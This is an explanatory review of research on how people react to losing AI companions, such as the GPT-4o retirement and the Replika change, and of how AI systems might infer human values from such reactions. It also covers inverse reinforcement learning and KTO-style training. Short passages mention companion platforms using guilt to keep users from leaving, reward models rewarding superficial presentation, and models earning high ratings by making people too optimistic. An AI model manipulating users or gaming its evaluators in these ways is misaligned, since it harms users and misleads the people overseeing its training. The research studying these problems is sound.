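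Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one version and to either personal topics or British politics. After every conversation, people rated how likeable and engaging the AI was, from 0 to 100. Each Friday, they also rated how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. The researchers call this sadness *separation distress* and use it as their measure of wanting.

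People found the two warm versions 11 points more engaging than the two cold ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the month, ratings of the warm versions fell by about 3 points, and ratings of the cold ones rose by slightly more. Separation distress rose by about 2 points a week, and somewhat faster with warmer versions. People also felt less understood as the weeks went on.

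These are small changes on a 100-point scale. Most of the rise in distress also came in the final week, when people were about to lose the AI, and sadness at an ending is a loss reaction. So the trial is good evidence that a loss reaction can grow while enjoyment shrinks, but weaker evidence that people had begun to crave the AI. However, people with warm versions scored about 6 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future.

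Since people may exaggerate their feelings in surveys, Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the AI. After a month of conversations, 44% stayed. In a separate study of people who had talked to the AI only once, 28% stayed. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so those who signed up for a month may have been keener from the start. Curiosity also played a part, because many people said goodbye to the coldest version, and 16% of them felt more negative towards it afterwards.

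The averages conceal different patterns. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their enjoyment and their separation distress rose or fell over the month.

| | Enjoyment rose | Enjoyment fell |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress rose | 44.8% | 23.4% |
| Separation distress fell | 12.7% | 19.1% |

Kirk and colleagues regard the 23.4% of participants who came to want the AI more while liking it less as showing signs of dependence. The analysis was exploratory and counted any rise or fall, however slight, so some people would fall into this group by chance. Distress rose for 68.2% of participants and enjoyment fell for 42.5%, so if the two had been unrelated, about 29% would have shown both. The actual figure was lower, so wanting and liking tended to move together.

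The comparison between versions is better evidence because people were assigned to them at random. For every 20 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern of rising distress and falling enjoyment. For every 12 who discussed personal topics with a warm version instead of politics with a cold one, one more showed it.

Talking to a warm version of an AI system for a month did not measurably improve people's emotional health or social lives compared with talking to a cold one. People felt a little better just after talking to a warm version, but that effect shrank over time. Those who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.09 standard deviations.

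This evidence doesn't compare having an AI companion with having none. The participants were paid to talk for a few minutes a day to a system they had not chosen. A lonely person who has confided in the same chatbot for a year might benefit more from it and also depend on it more.

### The removal of GPT-4o

In early August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to an older model, GPT-4o. Users began protesting within hours. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes from a user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring the model back, and the company restored it for paying customers. According to Fortune (2026), the company planned to decide when to retire GPT-4o by looking at how many people were using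 it.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that customers who had asked for the model back had wanted more time to move their work to a new one, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Newer models let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Users again described the shutdown as a bereavement, as in TechRadar's *I'm losing one of the most important people in my life*. Some tried to build their own copies through OpenAI's developer service, where the model was still available.

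OpenAI restored GPT-4o because people protested, and later retired it largely because few people used it. Protests and usage figures are both quite incomplete evidence of what people value.

If the 0.1% is a share of all users, and one user in twenty was paying, then about 2% of the paying users, who could choose GPT-4o, used it on a given day. The figure also leaves out people who used GPT-4o weekly rather than daily, and those who had already quit ChatGPT over its removal. Some people who preferred GPT-4o may have stayed with the default model out of inertia.

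More importantly, a count of users doesn't measure how much each of them would lose. Suppose that 1,000 people in a million use an old model, and that losing it would be as bad for each of them as losing $500. Together, they would lose the equivalent of $500,000. To make up for that, retiring the model would have to benefit each of the other 999,000 people by about 50 cents. It might well do so if the company spent the savings on better models, but we can't tell just from knowing that 0.1% of people use the old one.

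The protest has the opposite weakness, because it shows how strongly some people felt but not how many felt that way. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #keep4o on the social network X over nine days in August 2025. They came from only 381 accounts, and the ten busiest wrote 28% of them, including one that posted 79 times. The sample leaves out users who felt the loss but kept quiet, who preferred GPT-5, or who never noticed the change.

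People also write public posts to influence others. Nearly 40% of the replies in Lai's collection were addressed to Altman, who had the power to reverse the decision, so the people writing them had a reason to sound more upset than they were.

Two readers coded each post by hand. About 27% of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. Some did both. One user said that a companion named Rui could not exist on any other model. Another had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow. A better tool could make up for the second user's loss more easily than the first's.

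Some of the anger was about how OpenAI had acted. Lai found demands about users' rights in 28% of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, compared with 15% of the rest. The share was 52% among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", a very small group. Posts about lost choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or attachment. A system that learned what people value from the volume of protest would count resentment at being overruled as part of the value of GPT-4o.

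The two figures also come from different times, Lai's posts from the first week after the removal and OpenAI's 0.1% from almost six months later. In between, some protesters may have found that the newer models suited them, and others may have given up.

### Replika and the comparison with pets

Replika is an app that offers an AI companion, which users can treat as a friend, partner or spouse. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things no longer existed, including their Replika, a pet and their favourite brand. To separate grief from milder feelings, they asked first about disappointment and frustration, then about whether users would mourn the loss and whether life would have less meaning. Users answered on 100-point scales.

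| Imagined loss | Mourning | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| Pet | 75 | 81 |
| Replika | 64 | 75 |
| Favourite game character | 55 | 70 |
| Favourite brand | 47 | 64 |

Users expected to mourn their Replika less than a pet but more than any of the other products. However, they expected to be just as disappointed at losing their favourite app as at losing Replika, so a survey that measured only expected disappointment could rank the two equally.

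The scores are predictions, so they are subject to the errors people make when they forecast their feelings. The researchers recruited through Replika's official online communities, with the help of its chief executive, so the sample probably contains many devoted users. These participants also rated their expected mourning for a game character at 55 out of 100. Frequency of use explained more of the variation in expected mourning than the type of thing used, which fits both a valued relationship and a strong habit.

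In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind Replika, an AI companion app, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could see sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere, without warning. The companions remained, but they now changed the subject when users flirted with them. De Freitas and colleagues studied this change as a real case of loss.

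The researchers used software to classify the emotional tone of 12,793 posts in Reddit communities about Replika. There were about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day before the change, and 141 negative and 60 positive afterwards. Part of the increase came from people posting more, but the share of negative posts also rose by about 11 percentage points and stayed high for most of the month. That share had hardly changed in the same weeks of 2022. In late March, the company let existing users go back to the earlier version.

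Many users had paid for the feature, so some of the negative posts were ordinary product complaints. But others described rejection and heartbreak, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) reports that a later comparison found more sadness and more signs of poor mental health after this change than after the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5. In both cases, people who had described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to long for the old version.

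De Freitas suggests that users may also be distressed out of concern for the AI itself. Companion apps often talk as if they had needs and feelings, and users may feel responsible for them. Someone who believes their companion is frightened of being switched off may be upset on its behalf. Their distress would show compassion, and it could be just as strong if the companion had never done them any good.

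### Thirty disruptions

Two famous cases may not be typical. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026, across 19 platforms, when a company disrupted people's relationships with an AI system. In eleven, the company withdrew a whole service, a character or a model. In some others, it limited how long people could chat or what they could chat about. The most common reason was safety or regulation, as when Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations.

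Nineteen of these events had a clear date and enough discussion on Reddit to study. The researchers collected 7.1 million posts and comments, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it, and used software to estimate what share expressed anxiety, loneliness and other kinds of distress. To account for wider trends, they also tracked three unrelated communities, about films, mental health and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa.

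On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% when a disruption began, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 6%. The odds that it expressed suicidal feelings rose by an estimated 11.5%, although the 95% interval included no change. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal feelings before, a rise of that size would take the share to about 2.2%. That is a small change in a community's conversation, but the additional posts could come from people in serious danger.

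Suicidal expression rose more when a company took away something that sustained the relationship, such as the model itself or romantic conversation. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to save old conversations or temporary access to the old model. Stress tended to fall again over the following two weeks, which is consistent with people adapting.

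Do and colleagues could not follow individual users, so some of the change may reflect who chose to post. Their software relies on words and short phrases, so it may count discussion of someone else's suicide, and a teenager's death was one of the events that led to Character.AI's restrictions. The study listed an event only if users lost all access to a companion or if it provoked documented complaints, so it can't show how often people lose an AI system and hardly mind.

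### Hidden value or dependence

One interpretation of these reactions is that GPT-4o may have mattered enormously to a few people in a way that usage figures didn't show, as a village's only bus matters to the few residents who can't drive. There is some evidence that AI companions benefit users. De Freitas describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. But the relief did not build up over a week of use, and in another study, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot.

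People's distress may instead mean that they had become dependent. Kirk and colleagues' trial supports this reading, because warmth increased attachment without improving well-being. Some distress may even result from how the products are designed, since an audit that De Freitas cites found that five companion platforms all used tactics such as guilt to keep users from leaving. But the trial's participants had much shorter and shallower relationships with their AI than the people who mourned GPT-4o, and most did not show the pattern of dependence.

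Both readings are probably true of some users, and both can be true of the same person. A widower might get real comfort from a chatbot every evening and also stop answering his friends' calls because of it. The creative professional who lost a working partner fits the first reading best. The posts and surveys do not contain enough information to decide which reading fits people who grieved for a companion.

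A company that had already decided to retire a model could learn more by withdrawing it from users in random order over a couple of months. Before the first withdrawal, researchers would ask a random sample of users, including those who never post, how much they enjoyed recent conversations and what they used the model for. They would then compare people who had lost the model with those who still had it on work, sleep and friendships as well as mood.

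If the model was doing people good, those who lost it should be worse off in some of these respects until they found a substitute. If they were dependent on it, they would more likely have been enjoying it less before the loss, felt a sharp urge to return in the first days, and then been no worse off or even better off. Recovery of mood alone would not show dependence, since people also recover from losing a husband or wife.

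Researchers could ask people whether they would take a harmless pill that stopped them missing GPT-4o. Most smokers would gladly take one for cigarettes, but few widowers would want to stop missing their wives this way. This question would be more revealing than asking whether people still wanted the model back, since people who were mostly glad of their month off Facebook still wanted money to extend it. Researchers could also offer some users a new model with the same manner and the old conversations in its memory. Users who were content with that probably valued what GPT-4o did for them more than GPT-4o itself.

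The distress matters morally whichever reading is right. A doctor treats the misery of nicotine withdrawal as real suffering without concluding that the patient should go on smoking. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists the risk that a company will discontinue a companion among the ways such products can harm people, along with the lack of any natural end to the relationship. Yet no platform has deliberately designed how these relationships end, according to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026).

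Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they were warned before an AI interaction ended, especially if they were strongly attached. That is a good reason to give notice. It also means that two companies could withdraw equally valuable models and cause different amounts of distress because only one warned its users.

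## Inferring a value from a loss reaction

A learning system needs some assumption about how people's values produce their reactions before it can infer from someone's distress how much they valued a lost AI companion.

### Treating a reaction as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, model many kinds of human response in the same way, as a choice from a set of options. They assume that people tend to pick the option whose result they value most. To learn from a choice, a system must know what the options were and what each would have led to.

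For example, someone who switches off a robot could have let it finish what it was about to do. Switching it off shows that they would rather it stayed where it was.

Write r(c) for how much the person values the result of option c. Then

P(person picks c) = e^(β × r(c)) / (the sum of e^(β × r) over all the options)

The number β describes how reliably people pick the best option. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best one. With two options and a β of 1, the formula is the same one that turns differences in a reward model's scores into probabilities.

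Suppose a robot is about to cross a room. The system assigns equal probability to the person valuing the crossing at −2 and at 2, where standing still is worth 0. With a β of 1, the person would press the button 88% of the time in the first case and 12% of the time in the second. If they press it, the system should assign an 88% probability to their not having wanted the robot to cross.

Loss reactions can fit the same formula. If the woman opposite the park is offered £2,000 a year to give it up, her options are the park and the money, and refusing is evidence that she values the park more. Other cases are harder because nobody lists the options. A neighbour who never heard about the plan to close the park did not choose silence over protest, though an observer might think he did. Jeon and colleagues warn that a system that is wrong about the options may draw the wrong conclusion about what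 people value.

Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward or punish a robot according to whether it did better or worse than they expected. The researchers therefore interpret a punishment as a preference for the behaviour the person expected. It doesn't necessarily mean that the robot did badly. Similarly, a complaint about a replacement chatbot may mean only that it is worse than the old one.

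The system combines several reactions by multiplying their probabilities. Suppose the woman refuses the money, signs a petition and writes to the council, and each reaction is four times as likely if she values the park highly as if she doesn't. Together they favour the conclusion that she does by 64 to 1. But this is valid only if, given her values, each reaction is independent of the others. If she did all three because the same council letter had made her furious, the true odds may be closer to 4 to 1.

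The formula works better for prices and efforts than for feelings, because nobody picks grief from a set of options.

### Three explanations of one price

In this formula, people's mistakes are random. Loss aversion and habit both tend to push prices up, so a system needs to represent them separately. The following model is only an illustration:

price to give up = λ × value + habit

Here *value* is what having the thing is worth to the person, and λ is the weight they give to losing it. *Habit* is the extra money they want because they are used to the thing and would find it unpleasant to stop.

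Suppose a woman wants $20 to go without a crossword app for a month. The app could be worth $10 to her if her loss-aversion coefficient (λ) is 2 and habit adds nothing to her price. It could also be worth $20 if λ is 1 and habit adds nothing, or $5 if λ is 2 and habit adds $10. Repeating the question would only confirm the $20, but two other prices would help distinguish these possibilities.

One is a chooser's price, from someone who doesn't have the app and can receive either a month of it or some money. Choosers have nothing to lose and no habit, so in this model their price equals the app's value. The other is the woman's own price for a second month without the app, asked after the first. If her habit has gone by then, her price is λ × value.

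| Explanation of the $20 | Chooser's price | Second price |
|---|---|---|
| Value $10, λ = 2, no habit | $10 | $20 |
| Value $20, λ = 1, no habit | $20 | $20 |
| Value $5, λ = 2, habit $10 | $5 | $10 |

Each explanation now predicts a different pair of prices. The chooser's price is the value, the second price divided by the chooser's price is λ, and the fall from the first price to the second is the effect of the habit. A system needs to estimate λ and the habit's effect separately because some people would count the extra weight on losses, but not the habit, as part of what the woman values.

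The chooser's price is useful only if choosers would value the app as much as she does and know enough about it to judge. Since a person can't be both an owner and a newcomer, researchers have to compare separate groups. They could hand out mugs at random, but they can't randomly give people five years of doing crosswords, so the owners may simply be people who like crosswords more.

Using the second price assumes that a month without the app is long enough to end her habit and changes nothing else. She must still think of the app as hers and have learned nothing new about life without it. These are strong assumptions. When people's prices fell after a month off Facebook, the experiment couldn't establish how much of the fall came from habit.

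Adaptation adds another unknown, because the woman's reference point may move. After a month, she may regard life without the app as normal, so getting it back would be a gain. If the app is worth $10 to her, her λ is 2, and habit has no effect, her second price would be $10 instead of $20. A system that ignored adaptation would attribute half of her first price to habit and none to loss aversion.

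To check, the researcher could give her back the app and ask for a third price the same day. Mug owners asked for high prices within minutes of getting their mugs, so her reference point may recover quickly. A habit would probably take longer to rebuild. If her price returned to $20, loss aversion would be the better explanation, and if it stayed at $10, habit would be. This test works only if reference points recover faster than habits.

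Small errors matter too, because λ is a ratio. With true prices of $10 for choosers and $20 for the second month, λ is 2. If the measured prices were $13 and $17, the estimate would be 1.3, and if they were $7 and $23, it would be 3.3.

A person's λ may also change with their circumstances, so a researcher can't necessarily measure it in one situation and use it in another. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) proves that a perfectly rational planner can appear loss averse if some losses lead to an irreversible disaster. Suppose a tenant has $1,000 and will be evicted unless she pays $990 in rent tomorrow. She refuses an even chance of winning $60 or losing $20, which suggests a λ of more than 3, although she may value every dollar equally apart from the risk of eviction. After payday, she might accept the same bet. The proof shows that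 this pattern can arise without any extra dislike of losses, not that people's loss aversion is generally rational.

### Why behaviour is not enough

Suppose the three prices for the crossword app are $20 from owners, $10 from choosers and $20 after a month without it. One analyst concludes that the app is worth $10 and that owners exaggerate. Another concludes that it is worth $20 and that people who have never had it undervalue it by half. Both analysts predict the same prices, so collecting more prices would not settle the disagreement. The model yields the first answer only because it is built on the assumption that choosers are right.

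Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is completely general. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They then suppose that an observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

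Even this observer can't work out what the person wants, because any reward function fits the behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Suppose a man runs back into a burning house for a photograph album. The obvious explanation is that he treasures it, but he might instead want nothing and act on impulse, or hate the album and always do the opposite of what he wants. Each explanation can predict all of his behaviour perfectly if its planner applies to everything he does.

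The usual way to rule out silly explanations is Occam's razor, the preference for simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation. By this measure, the silly explanations are simple. The explanation that a person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what he does needs little more than a description of his behaviour. A sensible explanation also has to specify each of his biases and how strong it is in each situation. For instance, in a well-known experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to include the size of that effect for each product.

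A program can describe a person's behavior in terms of what they want and how they pursue it. If the program reverses everything the person wants and has them pursue the opposite of their wants, it predicts the same behavior and is barely longer. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a sensible account of a person's values from its exact reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for any reasonable programming language. They also conjecture that a sensible explanation is much longer than the silly ones, and support this with arguments about how complicated human biases are.

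People routinely work out what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to do this, people must share what they call *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what humans tend to want and what counts as a mistake. Watching behavior, however much of it, would not be enough to justify these assumptions.

Observing a person's brain activity as well as their actions might help show what they value. In one example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and stays in against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She may want to win his money and be thinking about the cards. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and be judging from his confidence that he will. We could tell which motive she had if we could see whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob's manner, but we would first have to know which activity in her brain represented the cards.

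Learning from behaviour can still be useful. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, so economists and machine-learning researchers both add assumptions to narrow them down. In one of their examples, researchers at Google Maps inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. It is fairly safe to assume that drivers usually choose reasonable routes, and much safer than assuming that someone's price for a park, or distress over a chatbot, is a reasonable measure of its value.

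### Assuming particular biases

One approach is to specify the kinds of mistakes people make, then estimate those mistakes and people's values together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. Its model divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures the person's impatience.

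With a k of 1, $100 today is worth $100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only $55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are moved thirty days later, they are worth about $3.20 and $3.40 today, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. When the thirty days have passed, the person will change their mind and take the $100.

Evans and colleagues applied this to a simulated person looking for lunch. On two of three trips, the person ended up at a doughnut shop. On the other, they took a long detour to a vegetarian café, avoiding the doughnut shop on the direct route. A system that allowed only for random mistakes inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as an error. The system that allowed for temptation gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, because it could explain the detour as a way to avoid temptation.

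Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% of them also thought the person preferred the café. That is too close to an even split to establish much, but it suggests that many people don't simply count how often someone chooses each option. A system that infers values from loss reactions shouldn't necessarily just count them either. A man who reinstalls a game every evening and deletes it every morning may want it gone, even if his evening reactions are stronger.

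Correcting for the wrong bias can be worse than correcting for none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who allows a month for a paper, works late into the night and still misses the deadline. She probably underestimated how long it would take. A system that attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting could conclude that she enjoys writing at night, and might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

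They tested whether a neural network could learn the biases instead. To avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, they assumed that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that people are nearly rational or that the system already knows what people want in some of the tasks. In tests with simulated people on small grids, learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But the gain in accuracy was much smaller than the loss from using a neural network to imitate planning. Today's networks might do better, but they would still need these assumptions.

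The same approach could be applied to loss by measuring how much a person overprices things whose true value is known, then correcting their other prices accordingly. But the tokens in the mug experiments had a known cash value, and a correction learned from them would have been close to zero, so it would have missed the endowment effect for mugs. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

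### Explaining a feeling away

Feelings don't fit the choice formula well, but they can still be evidence of what a person values. In *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, John Wentworth and David Lorell suggest that people have beliefs about what they value, that these beliefs can be wrong, and that people use their own pleasant and unpleasant reactions as evidence for or against them.

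One example is someone who tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys it and decides that it is good. Then they learn that it is made of ant larvae, feel disgusted and think less of it. Later they realize that the idea of putting any insect in their mouth automatically disgusts them. They would have felt this way whether or not the dish conflicted with their values, so their disgust is weak evidence that it does, and they partly restore their good opinion. Statisticians call this kind of discounting *explaining away*.

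A person's reaction to losing something can be evidence that they benefited from it. In an invented example, half the users of a companion app benefit from it. When it closes, 80% of those who benefited are distraught, compared with 10% of those who didn't. There is therefore an 89% chance that a distraught user was benefiting from the app.

Now suppose he checked the app compulsively all day, and that among such users, 95% of those who benefit and 80% of those who don't are distraught when it closes. If we again assume that half of the users benefit, the chance that he was benefiting falls to 54%. His distress is now almost uninformative, but it isn't evidence against the app, because it still raises the chance slightly from the original 50%.

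It is hard to decide which causes explain a reaction away, since every feeling has a cause. A father's grief for his child comes from how human attachment evolved, but it is still good evidence that he loved the child, because attachment is arguably part of loving someone. The insect disgust is different because it would probably have occurred anyway. Deciding whether nicotine craving or loneliness is more like the grief or the disgust takes another normative assumption. Wentworth and Lorell's proposal shows where that assumption is needed but doesn't supply it.

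### What people have left intact

A system may not need a reaction if it can see what people have taken care not to lose. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, imagine that Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door. A vase stands in the way, and she forgets to tell the robot not to break it. But she has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been avoiding it.

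Suppose that someone who didn't care about the vase would have a 10% chance of knocking it over each day. The vase would then have about a 4% chance of surviving 30 days. If someone who did care would certainly have kept it safe, an unbroken vase is about 24 times as likely if Alice cares as if she doesn't. The actual method simulates what Alice might have done in the past and looks for values that would make the room's present condition likely.

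In small simulated rooms, a method that inferred what a person wanted worked better than telling the robot to avoid changes. In one room, a toy train ran around a track. A robot penalised for any change immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays in the same place. In another room, a person had used one of her two batteries to keep the train running. A robot using the inference method concluded that she wanted the train to run, and used the second battery when needed. Robots that treated using a battery as an unwanted side effect let the train stop, unless their instructions included keeping it going.

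The method failed when the vase stood far from anywhere Alice would have walked. She had never had to avoid it, so the unbroken vase was not evidence of her values, and the robot broke it. When the robot was unsure where Alice had started, it considered routes on which she could have broken the vase, so it avoided the vase. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) describes a later version, which uses neural networks and succeeded and failed in the same rooms as the earlier one.

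Shah and colleagues give a more serious example of the same limit. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but human effort isn't what keeps it there, so the method would not learn that they want it. Reactions to loss, real or imagined, would be most useful in cases like this, since almost anyone would object to losing the oxygen.

Things may also survive because of power or cost more than because people care about them. A park might still exist because nobody could afford to build on it, and an unfair law might remain because the people it harms can't change it. Someone who has lived with that law for years may hate it. A system that inferred values only from what remains would tend to defend the status quo, including parts of it that few people would miss.

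### Removing one feature at a time

When people lose something, they usually lose several features at once. People who lost access to GPT-4o lost a warm manner, a familiar style and a tool for their work. Recording only that they were upset doesn't show which of these they would want in a replacement.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models handle a similar ambiguity in choices. For example, a user always picks an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. The model then predicts whether the user would pick an assistant that avoids harm and writes informally or one that is fair and writes formally. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value rather than the style.

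The nine models had an average score of 0.30, so they followed the style 70% of the time. Increasing the number of examples from 5 to 40 made no real difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. When the researchers told the models to follow the deeper value, the score rose only to 0.33. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning was often about the style.

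The examples fit both explanations equally well, so predicting the style wasn't a logical error. People predicted the user's choice correctly 91% of the time in a related test, but they were told which value the user preferred. Models also did well when told which values the options represented, so they seem to have struggled to work out the value themselves. The tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and newer ones may score differently. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested only what models infer from examples in a prompt, not what they learn from training on preferences.

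Separating the features can resolve the ambiguity in a way that more examples of the same kind can't. Researchers already do this to find out what a reward model has learned. *DynaCF* (2026) takes the reply people preferred, neutralizes its formatting, length or tone while keeping its content, and checks whether the reward model still scores it above the other reply. Suppose the preferred reply scores 3.0 and the other scores 2.0. If removing the headings and flourishes lowers the preferred reply's score to 1.6, the order reverses, so the reward model was relying on presentation.

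In *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model looks at two replies and suggests a feature that might have earned one of them the higher score, such as a concrete example. The researchers don't choose the features in advance. Another step removes the suggested feature from the higher-scoring reply and adds it to the lower-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first reply's score falls and the second reply's score rises.

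When GPT-4o suggested the explanations, between 35% and 38% passed, depending on the reward model. He and colleagues then trained smaller models on the results of such tests, which raised the pass rate to between 38% and 48%. More than half of the explanations still failed, even though they came from models trained for the task. The researchers used the successful explanations to improve the reward models. They added superficial features to worse replies and trained the reward models to keep preferring the better ones. This made the reward models harder to exploit and largely preserved their general accuracy.

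As with the two cafés, removing one feature at a time can miss features that substitute for each other. If a reply has both a summary and a clear final sentence, deleting either may hardly change its score. A rewrite may also change more than intended. Taking out an example, for instance, also shortens the reply.

These tests show what the reward model relies on, which may not be what people care about. Researchers could check by showing people the same original and rewritten replies. If removing the headings changes the model's preference but not people's, the model has learned to reward decoration. If it changes both, the headings may have been useful, for example by making a long answer easier to follow.

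## Using loss reactions to train AI systems

Two kinds of existing methods come close to training AI systems on loss reactions. Some borrow the mathematics of loss aversion, and others collect feedback after people have seen the consequences of an AI's reply.

### A training method based on prospect theory

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains a language model on replies that people have marked as good or bad, for example with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It doesn't need comparisons between replies. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on the value function from prospect theory.

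For each reply, the method works out how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began:

r = ln(probability now / probability at the start)

The reference point, z, is the average r of the replies the model would now write. The value of a reply is then

v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z)) if people marked it desirable

v = λ_U × σ(β(z − r)) if people marked it undesirable

Here σ is the logistic function, which reward models also use to turn score differences into probabilities. The number β controls how quickly v levels off, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights on desirable and undesirable replies. The penalty for each reply is its weight minus v, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.

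Suppose β, z and both weights are 1, and the model is now 7.4 times as likely to write a certain reply as it was at the start, so r is 2. Since σ(1) is 0.73, the penalty is 0.27 if people liked the reply and 0.73 if they didn't.

A "loss" in KTO is a reply that scores below the reference point. Nobody has had anything taken away, and nobody was asked what they had before. (Machine-learning researchers also call the penalty a loss, which is a third meaning of the word.)

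The weights determine how much approval a reply needs for training to make it more likely. When people disagree about a reply, the formula implies that equal weights make it more likely if more than half of them marked it desirable. If λ_U is 2 and λ_D is 1, more than two thirds must approve. But every thumbs-down still counts the same, whether the reply bored someone or cost them their savings. Where people have given scores, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving more weight to extreme ones, and a developer could similarly weight loss reactions by their size.

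They also tested whether weighting losses more heavily helps. They kept λ_U at 1, varied λ_D, and gave the resulting models four standard tests.

| Weights | General knowledge | School maths | Coding | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undesirable replies count double | 57.4 | 47.0 | 32.2 | 30.5 |
| Equal | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| Desirable replies count double | 58.1 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 45.3 |

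Doubling the weight on either undesirable or desirable replies lowered the same three of the four scores. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable replies 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones. They add that giving undesirable replies more total weight may work better where avoiding bad replies matters most, as in preventing toxic language. The reference point was more useful than loss aversion, since removing the reference point lowered the maths score by 4 points and the reasoning score by 3.6.

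These results aren't evidence about how much people's losses should count, because the tests measure knowledge and problem-solving. A model that gave one user in a thousand ruinous advice could still score well on them. Ethayarajh and colleagues also say that a value function for bets almost certainly differs from the way people judge text.

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) adds another part of prospect theory, the claim that people misjudge probabilities and tend to treat extreme outcomes as more likely than they are. For instance, a 60% chance of $50 might feel like 50%, and a 20% chance of $100 might feel like 30%. To imitate this, the method limits the influence of any word or part of a word whose probability has changed a lot during training. It also keeps updating the model used for comparison, because people's standards change as a model improves. This resembles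 the moving reference point in hedonic adaptation.

Models usually learn more from replies they have just written than from replies collected in advance. In instruction-following tests, training on fresh replies led to win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times higher. Humanline matched those win rates using replies collected in advance, and one version trained more than six times faster than its equivalent using fresh replies. Most of the improvement came from updating the comparison model. Liu and colleagues did not give losses more weight than gains, and they assumed that people misjudge the probabilities of text in the same way they misjudge the probabilities of winning money.

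### Feedback after simulated consequences

In ordinary RLHF, people judge a reply before anyone has acted on it, so a model can earn a high score by making them too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating what happens next and asking for feedback afterwards, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*).

How good an interaction with an AI was for someone can be estimated by its *foresight value* or its *hindsight value*. The foresight value is the value the person expects, given what they believe after talking to the AI. The hindsight value is calculated from the probabilities in a separate simulation of the world, which does not rely on what the AI told the person.

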